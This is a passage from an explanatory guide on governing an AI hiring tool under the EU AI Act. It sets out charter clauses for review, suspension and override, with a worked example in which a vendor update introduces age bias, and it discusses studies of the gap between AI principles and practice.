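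| "necessary" | A reasoned note on how much of each is enough for this tool | The HR director's quarterly sign-off, without reasons | Weak | Write a one-page risk note for the committee to approve | Head of legal |

The chain could make most of these repairs without a committee. It could appoint its overseers and hold the drill next week, for example. But it needs the committee to judge how much oversight is "necessary", and later to decide whether a suspended tool can go back into use.

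### The order of the repairs

The repairs take so few resources that a manager might start all seven on the same day and cancel the old quarterly sign-off at once. A dispute over a much larger plan shows the danger of this. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a US federal law under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, would evaluate the most capable models before release. Federal law would then replace state laws on the same risks.

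*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology critique of the OpenAI proposal of the same name, argues that the proposal's obligations form a sequence with unstated prerequisites, though they read as a list. The evaluations need methods that don't exist yet, such as a way to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. The audits need qualified auditors, who are scarce. Congress could override the state laws with one vote, while the methods and auditors would take years to develop. If Congress acted first, California's SB-53 could lose its force before a working replacement existed.

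OpenAI called for a phased approach. CAISI's evaluations would become mandatory only once it had enough expertise and capacity, and the state laws would stop applying only once the federal framework was "in place". But OpenAI didn't specify whether "in place" means when Congress passes the law or when CAISI can carry out the evaluations, and Khan's objection depends on which it means.

The supermarket chain has the same problem on a small scale. The quarterly sign-off is a poor check, but it is the only one. If the chain drops it when the charter takes effect, nobody will check the tool until the overseers are trained and the supplier has sent its figures. The chain should first appoint the overseers and test the off switch. It should then change the contract, because the training and the committee's reviews both depend on the supplier's figures. It should drop the old sign-off last, once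 a drill has shown that the new arrangement works.

### Six clauses of the charter

A full charter would settle all ten items on the checklist. These clauses cover the ones that matter most when people disagree or run out of time.

1. **Trigger.** Managers must send the committee any AI system that scores, ranks, monitors or schedules people before the company buys it, updates it or puts it to a new use. The committee's secretary, who works in the legal department, decides whether the review is minor, standard or full. A tool already in use goes to full review if its rejection rate for any monitored group rises by half or more above the group's average for the past three months.
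2. **Quorum.** The committee has seven members. Five must take part in a full review, including one who can analyse data and one who knows employment law. Nobody who bought or runs the tool may vote. A majority decides, and a tie counts as a refusal.
3. **Deadline.** The committee has two working days for a minor review, ten for a standard one and twenty for a full one. If it is late, the chief operating officer must free up members' time and may extend the deadline once, by ten days. After that the chief executive decides, under clause 6. Silence never counts as approval.
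4. **Power to suspend.** Either overseer can switch off a tool immediately without asking anyone. Only the committee can allow it back into use, and it must meet within three working days.
5. **Escalation.** A manager who disputes a decision, or an overseer who thinks the committee has ignored a problem, can go to the chief operating officer. The chief operating officer can make the committee reconsider once but can't change the result.
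6. **Override.** Only the chief executive can overrule the committee, and must give written reasons before the tool goes into use. The reasons go to the committee, the board of directors and the workers' representatives. An override lapses after 30 days. The chief executive can't lift a suspension while there is reason to think the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last sentence follows Article 26(5). If a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system may present such a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the national authority without undue delay. A company can't authorize its chief executive to ignore these duties.

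The deadline clause is the opposite of OpenAI's proposal, under which a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time. Khan criticises this as "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission", because the check would be weakest when the evaluators were busiest. The charter adopts one of the alternatives Khan suggests, a limited extension. OpenAI's concern about delay is still reasonable, because a committee that can block a tool by doing nothing never has to defend a refusal. The charter therefore passes late cases to someone who can find the members more time.

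### How the trigger sets the staffing

Suppose the committee receives 120 requests a year from across the company, covering purchases, updates and new uses. A minor review takes one person an hour, a standard review takes two people six hours each, and a full review takes five members eight hours each. These figures are invented.

| Review | Hours per request | Requests, narrow trigger | Hours | Requests, broad trigger | Hours |
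|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 84 | 84 | 66 | 66 |
| Standard | 12 | 30 | 360 | 30 | 360 |
| Full | 40 | 6 | 240 | 24 | 960 |
| Total | | 120 | 684 | 120 | 1,386 |

The number of requests is the same in both cases, but the broad trigger moves 18 of them from minor to full review. Each of those takes 39 more hours, which roughly doubles the total hours. If seven members share the work equally, each member's load rises from about two and a half weeks a year to about five.

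If the number of standard reviews stays at 30, the yearly total is 450 hours plus 39 for every full review. A committee with 900 hours can therefore manage eleven full reviews. The chain should estimate how many cases its trigger will send to full review before it budgets the members' hours. If it fixes the hours first, the secretary will be under pressure to classify difficult cases as minor.

The totals are also too low, because they leave out the overseers' weekly checks and the time managers spend preparing requests.

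### A Friday update

Late on a Friday afternoon in March 2028, the supplier updates the hiring tool. The old version recommended rejecting about 20% of applicants over 50, and the new one recommends rejecting 40%.

The charter requires a review before any update, but this fails immediately because the supplier runs the software on its own servers and updates it without asking. A charter binds only the company's own staff, so the contract has to require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available.

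Over the weekend, 100 people older than 50 apply, and the tool recommends rejecting 40 of them. On Monday morning, a recruiter starts confirming the recommendations. Each one looks reasonable, and after an hour the recruiter has rejected 25 of the 40 applicants. Then the overseer receives the weekly figures and switches off the tool.

The numbers justify that decision. If the true rate were still 20%, chance would produce 40 or more rejections out of 100 less than once in 100,000 weekends. A smaller employer with ten older applicants would see four rejections instead of two, and chance would produce at least four about one weekend in eight. That employer couldn't conclude much from one weekend and would have to test the new version on old applications.

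The chain should run that test too, since the applicants may have changed as well as the tool, for example if the chain had just advertised a job that requires a recent certificate. The committee has both versions score the same 1,000 past applications, and the new version again rejects twice as many people over 50 as the old one. The supplier explains that the update gives more weight to recent qualifications.

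If the supplier first sold the tool before December 2027, the chain's lawyers may ask whether Article 26 applies. A change in how the tool ranks people could well count as a significant change in design, so the chain assumes it does and informs the supplier and the authority on Monday.

Five committee members meet on Wednesday. The HR director has 300 jobs to fill before Easter and wants the tool back. They refuse by four votes to one, and the HR director goes to the chief operating officer, who asks them to reconsider. They refuse again. The chief executive can't overrule them, because there is still reason to think the tool discriminates by age. On Thursday the supplier restores the old version, and on Friday the committee approves it after a second test.

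None of the six clauses covers the 25 people whom the recruiter rejected on Monday morning. The charter needs a seventh clause, under which the committee decides how to correct a tool's mistakes before the tool goes back into use. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the chain can find the 25 applications and have someone reread them without the scores.

The test also worked only because the chain knew its applicants' ages. It doesn't record their ethnicity, so a similar fault affecting an ethnic minority could have lasted for months. Under the new Article 4a, a deployer may, in exceptional cases, process such sensitive data to detect bias, subject to strict safeguards, but the European Union didn't make this check compulsory.

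### Bringing the duties to the people who do the work

The overseers, the data analyst and the recruiters all have other jobs and may regard the charter as paperwork. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) tried one remedy at an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. They used action research, in which researchers try to change an organisation while they study it. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer.

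The company's products weren't high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare. The researchers condensed the parts of the AI Act most relevant to developers into 14 requirements. These were mainly duties of companies that build AI systems, so Article 26 wasn't among them. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on the list. In small groups, they wrote down what they already did about each requirement and what they could do next. Then the whole group ranked the ideas by impact and effort. The researchers surveyed the participants before and after the session, and followed three of the resulting tasks for eight weeks.

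Setting up a logging system took about 32 hours, and the engineers were glad to have it because they could finally trace errors customers reported. But the system still didn't record who had checked a result, a record the Act requires for certain high-risk systems. Checking whether users knew they were dealing with AI took two hours, and the existing design already met the requirement. Drawing diagrams of the system for the technical documentation took about eight hours, and the developers considered its value beyond compliance "negligible".

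Participants rated requirements high if they helped users or developers and low if they mainly served auditors. One wrote afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". However, seven of the eight agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources.

This was one workshop at one willing company, with no comparison group. A colleague ran it, and the surveys asked for participants' names, so some may have answered out of politeness. The hours and the unfinished logging work are better evidence than the change in attitudes. The company held an international certificate for AI management, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found that this didn't automatically make its developers aware of what the Act requires of each product. The supermarket chain shouldn't expect a signed charter to make its developers aware either.

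The study suggests that record-keeping is the part of the chain most likely to become a formality. Recruiters might take it more seriously if the overseer's weekly record included good applicants whom the tool had wrongly marked for rejection, since recruiters care about filling jobs. The people responsible for the repairs should also help write them. The head of purchasing, for example, probably knows which contract changes the supplier will accept.

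### An objection to the word "gap"

Researchers have written for years about a gap between AI principles and practice. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, offered five explanations, including that organisations had too many tools to choose from. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, think the gap metaphor is part of the problem. People who see a gap try to bridge it, and the field now has many toolkits and frameworks while the problem persists. Ruster and Davis did fieldwork with three AI start-ups and concluded that principles and practices are "integrated, nonlinear, and dynamically evolving" (quoted in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos).

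The Friday update partly supports them. Nobody at the chain had thought that overseeing the tool included helping people it had already rejected. The staff learned that from a failure, and comparing the Act with the company's files would not have revealed it beforehand.

But Article 26(2) is a legal duty with a start date. Once it applies, an inspector can ask who oversees the hiring tool, and the chain will either be able to name someone or not. A gap analysis records only where the chain stands on a particular day, so it doesn't imply that the text has one fixed meaning or that a repair will last. The objection does apply to a company that fills in the table once and never revisits it.

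*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) also rejects the idea of a single gap, but its findings would improve the table. They show that an ethical concern can go unnoticed, or be noticed but then outweighed, blocked or displaced. It can also shape a system at first and fade later. Each problem needs a different remedy. At the chain, the recruiter didn't notice the pattern, so the remedy was weekly figures. The HR director's 300 vacancies might have outweighed the concern if the charter had let the chief executive restart the tool. An overseer without the power to suspend the tool would have seen the problem but been unable to act.

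Fading is the hardest of these to prevent. In two years a new head of purchasing may renew the supplier's contract and drop the notice period to get a lower price. The chain would find out only by filling in the table again, which it should do every year and after every suspension.
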